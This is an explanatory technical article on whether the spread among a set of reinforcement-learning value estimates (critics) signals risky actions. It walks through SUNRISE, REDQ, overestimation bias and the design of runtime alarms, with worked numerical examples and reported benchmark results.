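# Q-function ensemble disagreement as a measure of action risk

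## What a set of value estimates is and what its spread can mean

Q-function ensemble disagreement is how much several neural networks differ in their estimates of the future reward of the same action. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers train such sets of networks mainly to make learning faster or steadier. Some also use the disagreement while the system is running. When the networks differ too much about an action, the system rejects it, switches to a preset safe action, or hands control to a person or a simpler controller. This assumes that large disagreement marks actions that are dangerous, or at least unlike anything in training. Whether it does depends largely on how the networks learned their estimates.

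### Rewards, values and critics

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes an agent interacting with an external environment. At each step the agent observes a state s (for a robot, perhaps its joint angles and speeds), takes an action a, receives a number r called the reward, and arrives in a next state s′. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The agent aims for a high return, which is the discounted sum of all future rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

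The Q-function gives the expected return of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the property that makes it learnable: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. From a single recorded step, then, the agent can compute

y = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

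where a′ is the policy's action in the next state. This y is the Bellman target, and training moves the network's estimate Q(s, a) towards it. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the network values the next action at 10. The target is 10, and a current estimate of 8 moves up. Because the target contains another estimate, from the same network or a slightly older copy, an error about the next state travels back to the present one. If the agent also picks a′ for having the highest estimate, the errors lean upwards (overestimation bias, which the section on REDQ explains).

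A network that estimates the Q-function is a critic. With a handful of possible actions an agent needs nothing more, since it can score them all and take the best. With continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, it cannot score them all, so actor-critic methods train a second network, the actor, to produce actions that the critic scores highly. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, is a widely used method of this kind and the base for several of the methods in later sections. It rewards the actor for behaving unpredictably as well as for succeeding, and it trains two critics towards the target

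y = r + γ · [ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

Here π(a′|s′) is the probability density that the actor assigns to its action, so the last term adds a bonus, scaled by α, for less probable actions. Taking the smaller of the two estimates counters overestimation. Haarnoja and colleagues found that one critic was enough to learn even a hard simulated walking task, but two made learning much faster. Both critics train towards the same target y, and the section on MSG covers how this affects their disagreement.

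### How critics come to differ

A critic ensemble is a set of critics for the same task. The spread, or disagreement, is the standard deviation of their estimates for one state and action. For N critics with mean Q̄:

spread(s, a) = √[ (1/N) Σ (Qᵢ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a))² ]

Critics with the same starting weights, data and order of training would give identical estimates, so the designer has to make them differ. The simplest way is to vary the starting weights. An untrained network is a random function, so five random draws give five different functions. Training adjusts each one until its outputs match the targets at the states and actions in the data. Many weight settings achieve that match, and the training loss does not directly constrain the outputs at other states and actions. Estimates there depend on where each network started and how it extrapolates. In *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*,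 Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020) give the intuition that predictions converge where there is data and remain diverse elsewhere.

The bootstrap, a standard statistical method, varies the data as well. Each critic trains on its own sample, drawn with replacement from the full set, which leaves out about 37% of the records. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to an agent that plays Atari games. Their network had ten output heads, which served as separate critics on top of shared layers, and a random mask determined which heads learned from each experience. The agent performed about equally well however much data the heads shared, so the final version trained every head on all the data. One explanation they offer is that each head had its own Bellman target, so small initial differences could grow as each head learned from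 its own estimates. They also cautioned that relying on initial diversity "will not work in all situations". A good game score is also only weak evidence that the spread is accurate.

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a comparison in which deep ensembles usually estimated the uncertainty of Q-values better than bootstrapping did. The networks in a deep ensemble typically differ only in their random starting weights and training order. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) splits the variance due to limited knowledge into one part that comes from the particular data collected and another that comes from the randomness of the training procedure. An ensemble that varies only its starting weights samples only the variance from training, because all its networks train on the same data.

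Random starting weights can fail in a way that matters a great deal for an alarm. Imagine an agent that has so far received a reward of zero everywhere. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every member of the ensemble may then simply learn to predict zero for all states, including ones the agent has never visited. The spread would be near zero exactly where the agent knows least. Their remedy gives critic k a second random network pₖ that training never changes, and uses the sum as the estimate:

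Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + pₖ(s, a)

Only fₖ is trained. Where there is data, it learns to offset pₖ so that their sum fits the target. Away from the data, training does not make fₖ offset pₖ, so the critics' estimates differ because their pₖ differ. For linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure yields exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of beliefs that the data justify. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. In a family of grid puzzles with a single rewarding sequence of moves, ensembles of 20 networks with these randomized prior functions handled large puzzles, while ensembles without them did not. In a pole swing-up task, only the version with priors ever earned a positive reward.

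Both experiments test exploration, where it is enough for some critic to rate an untried action highly. For an alarm, the size of the spread must also be meaningful, and the guarantees of that are weak. *Improving the Diversity of Bootstrapped DQN by Replacing Priors With Noise* (2022) states that priors guarantee diversity only at states that are absent or rare in the training data. This is a drawback for exploration late in training but close to what an alarm needs. More worryingly, *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that a finite ensemble need not give meaningful estimates for extreme inputs. Pearce and colleagues analysed a method closely related to randomized priors, in which each network's weights are pulled towards their own random draw. They found that in general it centres the estimates correctly but understates their variance,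 so a spread of 2 does not directly give the probability of being wrong by 2.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Returns can be uncertain because the agent has seen too little or because the environment is random. The first kind is epistemic uncertainty, which more experience would reduce. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much experience the agent gathers. The law of total variance separates them. Let Z be the return of an action and θ a hypothesis about the environment, of which each critic represents one:

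Var(Z) = E[ Var(Z | θ) ] + Var( E[Z | θ] )

The first term on the right, the aleatoric part, is the randomness that would remain if θ were known, averaged over hypotheses. The second, the epistemic part, is how much the expected return varies across hypotheses. An ordinary critic outputs an expected return, so the variance across an ensemble (the spread squared) estimates only the second term.

A coin illustrates this contrast, and Osband and colleagues use one for the same purpose. Suppose heads pays 1 and tails pays 0, and every bias is equally likely before any flips. After one head and one tail, the expected payoff is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.05 is epistemic and 0.20 aleatoric. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the total is still 0.25, but the epistemic part has dropped to about 0.002. The estimates in a well-made ensemble would now all be close to 0.5, although the next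 flip would be just as unpredictable as before.

In practice, the two are harder to separate, and *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* notes that ensemble estimates typically contain both kinds of uncertainty. One reason is sampling error. The variance of an average of n returns is the variance of a single return divided by n, so if the agent has tried two actions equally often and one has noisier returns, critics trained on different samples will differ more about the noisier one. A large spread can therefore come from noise that the agent has not yet averaged out, as well as from novelty.

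Some methods estimate both parts explicitly, using distributional critics. Each critic predicts a set of quantiles of the return (the values it exceeds 10% of the time, 20% of the time, and so on), where an ordinary critic predicts only the mean. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) measures epistemic uncertainty as the variance between networks at each quantile, averaged over quantiles. For aleatoric uncertainty, it averages the networks' predictions first and then takes the variance across quantiles. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses the same split for ensembles. The two parts again sum to the total, but the epistemic part differs from the one in the formula above. If two networks predict the same mean return but disagree about how widely returns vary, their means have no spread, but the quantile-based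 epistemic uncertainty is above zero.

### Five critics and three actions

Suppose five critics score two actions in the same state. For action A they give 10.1, 9.9, 10.0, 10.2 and 9.8, with a mean of 10.0 and a spread of 0.14. For action B they give 12, 4, 15, 7 and 13, with a mean of 10.2 and a spread of 4.07. The agent's choice depends on the rule it uses to combine each action's five scores.

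| Rule | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 10.0 | 10.2 | B |
| Highest mean plus spread | 10.14 | 14.27 | B |
| Highest mean minus spread | 9.86 | 6.13 | A |
| Highest minimum | 9.8 | 4 | A |
| Refuse if spread exceeds 1 | 0.14 | 4.07 | B refused, A allowed |

Adding the spread to the mean suits an agent that is still exploring, since B might be worth 15 and trying it would show whether it is. Subtracting the spread gives a lower confidence bound, which suits an agent that must avoid surprises. B's mean is only slightly higher than A's, so subtracting about a twentieth of the spread is enough to make the agent choose A.

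Refusal works differently from the other four rules, which compare actions and always choose one. It applies a threshold to a single proposed action and either allows or blocks it. If it blocks the action, the system needs an alternative. Here the system could fall back on A, but in a state where every available action has a wide spread, it would have to hand off control.

All five critics value a third action, C, at about −50, perhaps because the agent has driven off this bridge many times in simulation. Their estimates have a spread of 0.14, the same as for A. Any rule that includes the mean or the minimum places C far below A and B, but the refusal rule lets C through because it considers only the spread. An agent that always takes the best-scoring action would rarely propose C, but a badly trained actor or random exploration could, and in some states every available action may be about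 as bad. The critics can also agree on a high value for a harmful action if the reward leaves out the harm.

### Unfamiliar and harmful

Action C illustrates the difference between two properties that are often both called "risky". An action is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, when it is unlike the states and actions in the training data. It is harmful when it leads to a bad outcome. At best, the spread measures how unfamiliar an action is.

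Clements and colleagues built a small grid world in which an action can be risky even when the critics agree on its value. The agent can reach its goal along a cliff ledge or by a longer, safe path. On the ledge, a gust of wind has a 5% chance of knocking it off. The ledge has the higher expected return, 4.8, against a certain 4 for the safe path. Once an agent has walked the ledge often enough, accurate critics will all estimate its value at 4.8, so neither the small spread nor the high mean gives the agent a reason to avoid it. The agents that learned to take the safe path did so because their designers subtracted a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty. The penalty did not include epistemic uncertainty, which the spread estimates.

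The best direct measurements of the gap between detecting novel inputs and detecting errors come from image classification, where wrong outputs are easy to identify. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) asked how many of a classifier's errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. They simulated the detector with labels showing which images came from outside the training distribution, and tested it across 27 datasets and two network designs. When the outside images showed kinds of object absent from training, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. The missed errors were on images from within the training distribution. The detector missed a larger share when the outside images had been altered, for example by brightening or blurring, or manipulated by an attacker. It also rejected many altered images that the classifier had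 labelled correctly. At one brightness setting, the classifier was still right about 80% of the time.

The argument applies to agents as well as classifiers, although a wrong label is a simpler kind of failure than a harmful action. It requires only that the familiar cases and the safe cases be different sets.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | The safe path in the windy grid. An alarm for novelty rightly stays silent. | The cliff edge, or action C. The alarm stays silent and misses the failure. |
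| **Unfamiliar** | A brightened photograph that the classifier still labels correctly. The alarm sounds for nothing. | A simulated spacecraft coming in to land with an engine jammed on one command. The alarm rightly sounds. |

How well the spread works as an alarm therefore depends on how an application's cases divide among the four cells. If most harm comes from novel situations and most novel situations are harmful, an alarm for novelty will work nearly as well as an alarm for harm.

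### Building and judging an alarm

To turn a score into an alarm, a designer has to choose a threshold, usually by running the trained agent under normal conditions, recording the scores and placing the threshold near the top of their range. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) does this for eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander, the source of the jammed engine in the table. Most of the detectors use a high percentile of the normal scores, which fixes the rate of false alarms in advance. At the 99th percentile, one normal step in a hundred triggers the alarm, so a controller making ten decisions a second would have a false alarm every ten seconds.

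An alarm can miss a failure or sound when nothing is wrong, and moving the threshold trades one error for the other. For example, four harmful actions might have spreads of 5, 3, 2 and 0.1, and five harmless ones might have spreads of 4, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 1.5, the alarm catches three of the four harmful actions and raises one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 adds a second false alarm without catching the fourth harmful action.

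AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless action, and the harmful action has the larger spread in 13 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.65.

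The false-positive rate at 95% detection is a stricter measure. It is the share of negative cases flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the positive ones. With only four harmful actions, the threshold must catch all four, so it has to fall below 0.1, where it also flags every harmless action, a rate of 100%. A single harmful action on which the critics agree is enough to make the alarm useless at this setting, though the AUROC barely reflects it. Papers can differ in which class they count as positive, so comparing their rates requires checking this. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), for instance, treats familiar images as the positive class, so its 95% refers to familiar images accepted.

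Neither measure depends on how common harm is, but the share of alarms that are correct does. If one action in a thousand is harmful, an alarm that detects 95% of harmful actions and has a 5% false-positive rate gives about 53 false alarms for each correct one. Mittag and colleagues recommend also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects that share, and the delay between the start of a fault and the first alarm.

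They injected nine kinds of fault, from noisy sensors to a jammed engine, into flights by one trained agent, and compared scores after the fault with scores at the same time steps of fault-free flights. Averaged over the nine faults, disagreement within an ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.874 for the best detector. Both used sets of networks that predict the next state, so neither figure directly tests critics. The comparison is also a little unfair to disagreement, because the best detector measures how far the observed next state lies from the predicted ones, which is possible only after the action. Disagreement can be computed from the current state and the proposed action, in time for a system to refuse the action.

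This benchmark counts every time step after a fault begins as a positive case, whether or not the lander is harmed, so the score of 0.720 measures how well spread detects novelty. To test whether spread is also related to harm, researchers have to measure harm separately, for example as collisions, damage or lost return. If harm comes in degrees, the natural measure is a rank correlation, which compares the order of the actions by spread with their order by harm. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. An alarm can have a high AUROC for novelty and a rank correlation with harm near zero if most of the novel situations in the test are benign.

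## SUNRISE: spread as a weight on learning and a bonus for exploring

SUNRISE is a training method that uses the spread of a critic ensemble to set how strongly each piece of experience changes the critics and to choose which action to try next. Lee, Laskin and colleagues (*SUNRISE*, 2021) designed it as an addition to existing algorithms, mainly SAC for continuous actions and Rainbow, an improved version of the Atari-playing DQN, for discrete ones. It has no alarm and never refuses an action, but it is relevant to alarms because it treats a large spread in opposite ways within one training run, and because its good scores are easy to mistake for evidence that the spread measures risk.

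### One round of training

The SAC version trains N complete agents (five in the experiments), each with its own actor and critic. The agents share only a replay buffer, which stores the past steps they learn from.

1. Each actor proposes an action for the current state. All the critics score every proposal, and the system takes the one with the highest mean plus λ times the spread.
2. The environment returns a reward and a next state. The system stores the step along with one random bit per agent, which is 1 with probability β. An agent whose bit is 0 never trains on that step. These bits are the bootstrap masks.
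3. The system draws a batch of stored steps. For each step, actor i picks a next action a′, and critic i gets the target yᵢ = r + γ[Q̄ᵢ(s′, a′) − α log πᵢ(a′|s′)], where Q̄ᵢ is a slowly updated copy of critic i.
4. Critic i reduces the weighted error w(s′, a′) · (Qᵢ(s, a) − yᵢ)². The weight w is smaller when the slow copies disagree about a′.
5. Actor i trains against critic i, as in ordinary SAC.

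The masks mattered little. Lee and colleagues tried β at 0.5 and 1, and 1 usually gave the best results. At that setting every critic trains on the same batches, so the critics differ because they start from different random weights and each has its own target. The spread can therefore miss errors in the shared data. If a faulty sensor corrupts the stored rewards, all five critics learn from the same wrong numbers, and their estimates may well agree.

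### The weight on learning

Lee and colleagues reasoned that when the critics disagree about the next action, the Bellman target is probably poor and should count for less. Their weight is

w(s′, a′) = sigmoid(−T · spread(s′, a′)) + 0.5

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and T is a positive constant that sets how quickly the weight falls. For the robot simulations they chose T from 10, 20 and 50.

| Spread | w at T = 10 | w at T = 20 | w at T = 50 |
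|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A spread is never negative, so the sigmoid term is at most 0.5 and the weight stays between 0.5 and 1. Even a step with a very uncertain target counts at least half as much as one on which the critics agree perfectly. Lee and colleagues say only that this floor was stable in practice. A plausible reason is that, without it, the weight would approach zero where the critics disagree most. They would then learn almost nothing from new experience there, and their disagreement would persist.

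The weight also flattens out quickly as the spread grows. At T = 10, spreads of 0.5 and 50 get almost the same weight, so the weight distinguishes near-agreement from disagreement but barely reflects how large the disagreement is. The spread at which the weight flattens depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward doubles the spread and lowers the weights, even though no action has become riskier. A fixed alarm threshold on the spread would also be sensitive to reward units.

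### The bonus for exploring

The rule in step 1 is an upper confidence bound. *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (Chen, Sidor and colleagues, 2017) had already applied it to Atari games, scoring every available action. For continuous actions, SUNRISE scores only the actions its actors propose.

Lee and colleagues tried values of λ from 1 to 10. At λ = 10, the bonus can outweigh a very bad estimate. Action A in the earlier five-critic example, with a mean of 10 and a spread of 0.14, scores 11.4. An action with a mean of −20 and a spread of 4.07 scores 20.7, so the agent would try it first. That is sensible in a simulator, which can simply be reset after a crash.

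SUNRISE therefore uses the same disagreement to encourage trying an action and to give its estimated value less weight in training. These uses are compatible because trying the action provides the data that makes the critics' estimates converge, and until they do, the estimated value is a poor basis for other estimates. A large spread alone is thus not a reason to take or avoid an action. That choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much the agent could gain by learning more. Even for the narrower aim of earning reward, *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best degree of optimism varies between tasks and over the course of learning.

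When Lee and colleagues evaluated the trained agents, they did not use the spread to choose actions. The Atari version took the action with the highest mean estimate, and the SAC version averaged the five actors' preferred actions. If some actors steer left around an obstacle and others steer right, the averaged action may go straight into it, and the procedure does not check whether the critics' estimates for that action agree.

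The bonus also affects how well an alarm based on the spread would work if added afterwards. An agent that has sought out actions its critics disagree about has tried many of them, including bad ones, and the critics' estimates for those have probably converged. The alarm would then miss the bad actions, as the refusal rule missed action C in the earlier example.

### What the experiments found

Lee and colleagues first tested SUNRISE on simulated robots from OpenAI Gym, a standard set of tasks, after 200,000 steps of experience. The scores are average returns over ten runs, with standard deviations.

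| Task | SAC | SUNRISE |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 4474 ± 701 | 4502 ± 444 |
| Walker | 300 ± 922 | 1237 ± 1124 |
| Hopper | 1781 ± 737 | 2643 ± 472 |
| Ant | 980 ± 253 | 1502 ± 484 |
| SlimHumanoid | 1372 ± 473 | 1927 ± 375 |

The gain is negligible on Cheetah and between 40% and 53% on Hopper, Ant and SlimHumanoid. On Walker the average quadrupled, but the runs varied so much that the figure is unreliable. The comparison also favours SUNRISE somewhat, because Lee and colleagues picked T, β and λ from up to 18 combinations for the best performance on these tasks, while the SAC scores are the best from earlier papers.

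On the DeepMind Control Suite, where the agent sees only camera images, SUNRISE was added to RAD, a version of SAC that trains on randomly cropped images. SUNRISE had a higher average score than RAD alone in 11 of 12 comparisons (six tasks, each after 100,000 and 500,000 steps). The exception was catching a ball in a cup after 100,000 steps, where SUNRISE scored 633 and RAD scored 666. Most of the gains at 500,000 steps were small, because RAD was already close to the maximum on several tasks. SUNRISE also beat Rainbow on 23 of 26 Atari games after 100,000 interactions, though with only three runs per game.

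In the most direct test of the spread, Lee and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every training reward and evaluated the agents on the true rewards. SUNRISE learned faster and reached higher returns with the weighting than without it, most clearly on SlimHumanoid. They then increased the noise on that task and compared the weights with random numbers between 0.5 and 1, which did worse. This suggests that the spread carries some information about which targets are unreliable, but the control is imperfect. Random weights average 0.75, while weights based on the spread may lie mostly near 0.5, so the two versions may also have differed in how strongly they learned overall.

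In a separate test of exploration, a pole-balancing task with rare rewards, the bonus led to much faster learning than picking one actor at random for each episode.

Two other experiments tested whether the ensemble was necessary. On Ant, returns rose with the number of agents and levelled off at around five, and the other Gym tasks were similar. On SlimHumanoid, five agents with 256 units per hidden layer beat a single agent with 1,024, even though the single agent had roughly three times as many weights as the five combined. The single agent made five updates per step to match the ensemble's amount of training.

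More recent work also favours several networks over one large one, but mainly for the benefit of averaging their estimates rather than for measuring uncertainty. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, note that MeanQ, a simpler method that uses the average of the members' estimates as its target, outperformed SUNRISE on the same Atari benchmark. They applied MeanQ to a much larger Atari agent called BBF. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is average human play, one BBF network scored 0.84, five scored 0.96, and a single network widened to about the size of all five scored 0.72. Averaging cancels part of the members' individual errors, so an ensemble can raise returns even if its spread is a poor guide to where those errors are.

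### Is the spread calibrated?

Lee and colleagues state that an ensemble can produce "well-calibrated uncertainty estimates" on unseen inputs. An estimate is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% intervals contain the truth about 80% of the time. Their demonstration is a toy problem in which they trained ten small networks on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³ and plotted the mean and variance of the predictions. The plot shows the predictions spreading apart away from the data.

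Unlike the critics in SUNRISE, the toy networks have one input and fixed targets. A critic's targets include its own estimates and shift throughout training. The toy example also used ten networks and a β of 0.3, so each network trained on about a third of the points, whereas the agents usually did best with no masking. A plot that fans out shows that uncertainty grows in the right places, but not that it is the right size.

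They cite *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) for the general claim. That paper uses the same toy curve, but its networks predict a variance as well as a mean. It also tests the simpler measure that SUNRISE uses, the variance among networks that each output a single number, and finds it badly calibrated. When five such networks predicted the release years of songs, their 80% intervals contained only 20% of the test observations.

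Part of that shortfall is expected because the observations include random variation that disagreement is not meant to measure. An alarm also doesn't need full calibration, as long as riskier actions get larger spreads. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found some support for this kind of ranking when they showed letters to networks trained on handwritten digits. The networks disagreed more about letters that looked unlike any digit. They agreed most about the letter I, which resembles a 1, so errors on the letters that looked most like digits were the hardest to catch. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), which proposes another way to weight noisy targets, adds that sampled ensembles miss some aspects of uncertainty.

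None of the SUNRISE experiments compares spread with harm, so the higher returns show only that the weighting and the bonus helped the agents learn.

### Later uses

*HypEMBER* (Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues, 2026), a recent descendant of SUNRISE, does use the spread to choose actions after training. It keeps SUNRISE's weight on learning and exploration bonus, but a second set of networks generates the parameters of each actor and critic so that they adapt to the physical properties of the system they control. In deployment, it reverses the sign of the bonus and chooses the action with the highest mean Q-value minus λ times the spread, a lower confidence bound that penalizes disagreement.

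Botteghi and colleagues trained five agents without noise, then tested them with noisy sensors, wrong values for the physical parameters, or both. The tasks were to stabilize a system governed by a chaotic equation that describes flame fronts, among other things, and to steer a particle through swirling flow. In one flow example with noisy sensors, HypEMBER scored −316 and SUNRISE −630 (closer to zero is better). Without noise, SUNRISE was slightly ahead, at −8.8 against −9.75. Since the two methods also use different networks, these scores do not isolate the effect of the new rule.

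The results are more mixed when HypEMBER is compared with and without the rule. Subtracting the spread helped slightly in the flow task. On the chaotic equation, it helped when the sensors were noisy, but not when only the physical parameter was wrong. The critics' spread rose when sensor noise was added, as it should if noise produces unfamiliar readings. But a wrong parameter value often still lies within the range seen in training, so it may not make the critics disagree, which could explain the difference.

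The spread may also be linked to danger. Even without noise, the critics' estimates differed more where the flow was fastest, and Botteghi and colleagues point out that a wrong action there changes the particle's path the most. They show this on maps of the flow, but do not measure how well the spread predicts failures or test when a controller should refuse or hand over control.

SUNRISE is still used as a training method. In *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design*, Barlas and Salako (2025) trained agents to choose measurements that would locate two hidden objects, then tested them with one to five objects. Of the four existing algorithms they compared, SUNRISE gathered the most information except when there was only one object. It took about 21 hours to train, against 13 for REDQ, another ensemble method. On a second task, learning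 a person's preferences between baskets of goods, SUNRISE did worse than a variant of REDQ and, under the training conditions, slightly worse than REDQ itself. Barlas and Salako suggest that SUNRISE may not handle overestimation well on this task because each of its agents relies on a single critic.

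## REDQ: overestimation bias and the size of the ensemble

REDQ (randomized ensembled double Q-learning) trains ten critics to control overestimation bias. Like SUNRISE, it has no alarm. It also never computes the critics' spread. It is relevant here because proofs and experiments on REDQ show what adding critics changes. More critics give a steadier average, but they do not cancel an error that all of them make, and the spread does not reveal that error.

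### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose three actions all have a true value of 0, and a critic's estimate of each is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the others. Each estimate is right on average. But if an agent takes the highest of the three estimates, that estimate is −1 only when all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight, and +1 otherwise. Its expected value is 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75, although the true value of every action is 0.

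Now suppose two independent critics score each action and the agent keeps the lower score. That score is +1 only if both critics overestimate, which happens with probability 1/4. All three actions then score −1 with probability (3/4)³ = 27/64, and the expected maximum falls to 37/64 − 27/64, or about 0.16. With the lowest of three critics it is about −0.34, so the bias becomes negative. Averaging the critics also lowers the bias, but more slowly, and never below zero.

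| Critics | Expected maximum, using the lowest score | Expected maximum, using the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 3 | −0.34 | 0.47 |
| 10 | −0.99 | 0.26 |

The inflated maximum also raises the estimates for earlier states through the Bellman target. An actor-critic agent has the same problem even though it does not compute a maximum over actions, because its actor learns to favour actions that the critics score too highly.

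### From Double Q-learning to Maxmin

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, uses one critic to pick the action and a second to score it. In the example, the second critic's errors are independent of the choice, so the expected score is 0. If the actions differ in true value, the first critic sometimes picks a worse one, so the method underestimates the value of the best action.

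*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) showed that overestimation on Atari games was more common and more severe than researchers had recognized. Its remedy, Double DQN, trains one network and uses an older copy as the second critic. But the copy shares many of the original's errors, so some overestimation remains. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two critics and used each to evaluate the actions selected by the other. Their agent beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games and overestimated less.

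For actor-critic agents, *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) found the Double DQN remedy ineffective. It introduced TD3, which, like SAC, uses the lower of two critics' estimates in the target, a method called clipped double Q-learning. Taking the minimum can lead to underestimation, as *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. *Averaged-DQN* (2016) instead averaged the estimates from the last several versions of a single network, which makes the target less noisy.

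Maxmin Q-learning extends the minimum to any number of critics. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, derived its bias for the case where every action has the same true value and every error is uniform between −τ and τ. With N critics and A actions, it is

bias = γτ(1 − 2t), where t = A! / [(1 + 1/N)(2 + 1/N) … (A + 1/N)]

For three actions and γ = 1, the bias is 0.50τ with one critic, 0.09τ with two and −0.16τ with three, so it changes sign at the same point as in the example above. For eight actions, the bias is positive with three critics (0.13τ) and negative with four (−0.06τ), so the right number of critics depends on the task.

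Zero bias is not always best for learning. Lan and colleagues built a small problem in which the agent can stop and receive nothing or continue to a state with eight actions whose rewards are noisy. Overestimation draws an agent towards noisy actions, because large errors in the value estimates produce high maxima. When the noisy actions had a slightly positive expected reward, ordinary Q-learning found the right policy fastest and Double Q-learning settled on the wrong one. When their expected reward was slightly negative, Double Q-learning was fastest.

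### How REDQ works

In Maxmin, the size of the ensemble also sets the strength of the correction. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (REDQ; Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) separates the two. REDQ has N critics and computes each target from a random subset of M. The standard settings are N = 10 and M = 2. The SAC version works as follows.

1. The actor takes one action in the environment, and the system stores the step.
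2. The system draws a batch of 256 stored steps and picks two of the ten critics at random.
3. For each step in the batch, it computes the target y = r + γ[min(Q̄ᵢ(s′, a′), Q̄ⱼ(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′|s′)], where i and j are the chosen critics and Q̄ marks a slowly updated copy.
4. All ten critics train towards this same y.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 twenty times, then updates the actor once, towards actions with a high average score across all ten critics.

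Standard SAC makes one update per environment step. Making twenty gets more learning out of each step, which matters when experience is slow or expensive to collect. But errors can also spread from one estimate to another over those twenty updates before any new data can correct them, so overestimation bias needs tighter control.

The critics train on the same batches and toward the same target, so they differ only in their random starting weights. In SUNRISE, each critic has its own target.

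### What the number of critics changes

Chen and colleagues analysed a simplified version of REDQ that keeps a separate value for each state and action and takes the highest-scoring next action. They assumed that before an update the critics' errors average zero, are independent across critics and actions, and for any given action follow the same distribution in every critic. Their Theorem 1 concerns the expected bias of the target and has four parts:

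- For a fixed M, the bias does not depend on N.
- With M = 1, the bias is zero or positive.
- Raising M never raises the bias.
- If the errors have an upper limit, the bias is negative once M is large enough.

The first part holds because the critics are interchangeable. A random pair from ten critics has the same distribution as a random pair from a hundred, so the expected maximum in the three-action example is 0.16 in both cases.

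N changes the variance of the average. If the errors are independent, the average of ten critics has a tenth of the variance of one, and in the example its typical error falls from 1 to 0.32. The actor benefits directly because it trains on that average, but the target does not, since each update still uses only two critics. Theorem 2 covers a variant that averages the target over all possible pairs (45 for ten critics), which makes the target's variance go to zero as N grows.

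REDQ's target also contains a penalty on disagreement, although the algorithm never calculates one. The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the distance between them. Averaged over all pairs, REDQ's estimate of the next action's value is therefore

mean of the critics − ½ × mean absolute difference between pairs of critics

In the earlier five-critic example, the two critics in a pair differ by 5.6 on average for action B, which lowers its value from 10.2 to 7.4. The critics nearly agreed on action A, so its value drops only from 10.0 to 9.9.

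### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested REDQ on four simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They compared it with SAC and with MBPO, a method that learns a model of the environment and trains partly on steps simulated by that model. These are the average returns over five runs at the end of training:

| Task and environment steps | SAC | MBPO | REDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
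| Hopper, 125,000 | 2404 | 3131 | 3517 |
| Walker2d, 300,000 | 2556 | 3537 | 4589 |
| Ant, 300,000 | 2485 | 5774 | 5369 |
| Humanoid, 300,000 | 1633 | 4199 | 4674 |

REDQ's average return was 1.4 times MBPO's halfway through training and 1.1 times at the end. REDQ had 26% to 70% as many parameters as MBPO, which took about 75% longer to run. REDQ reached a return of 5,000 on Humanoid in 255,000 steps, while SAC needed 945,000.

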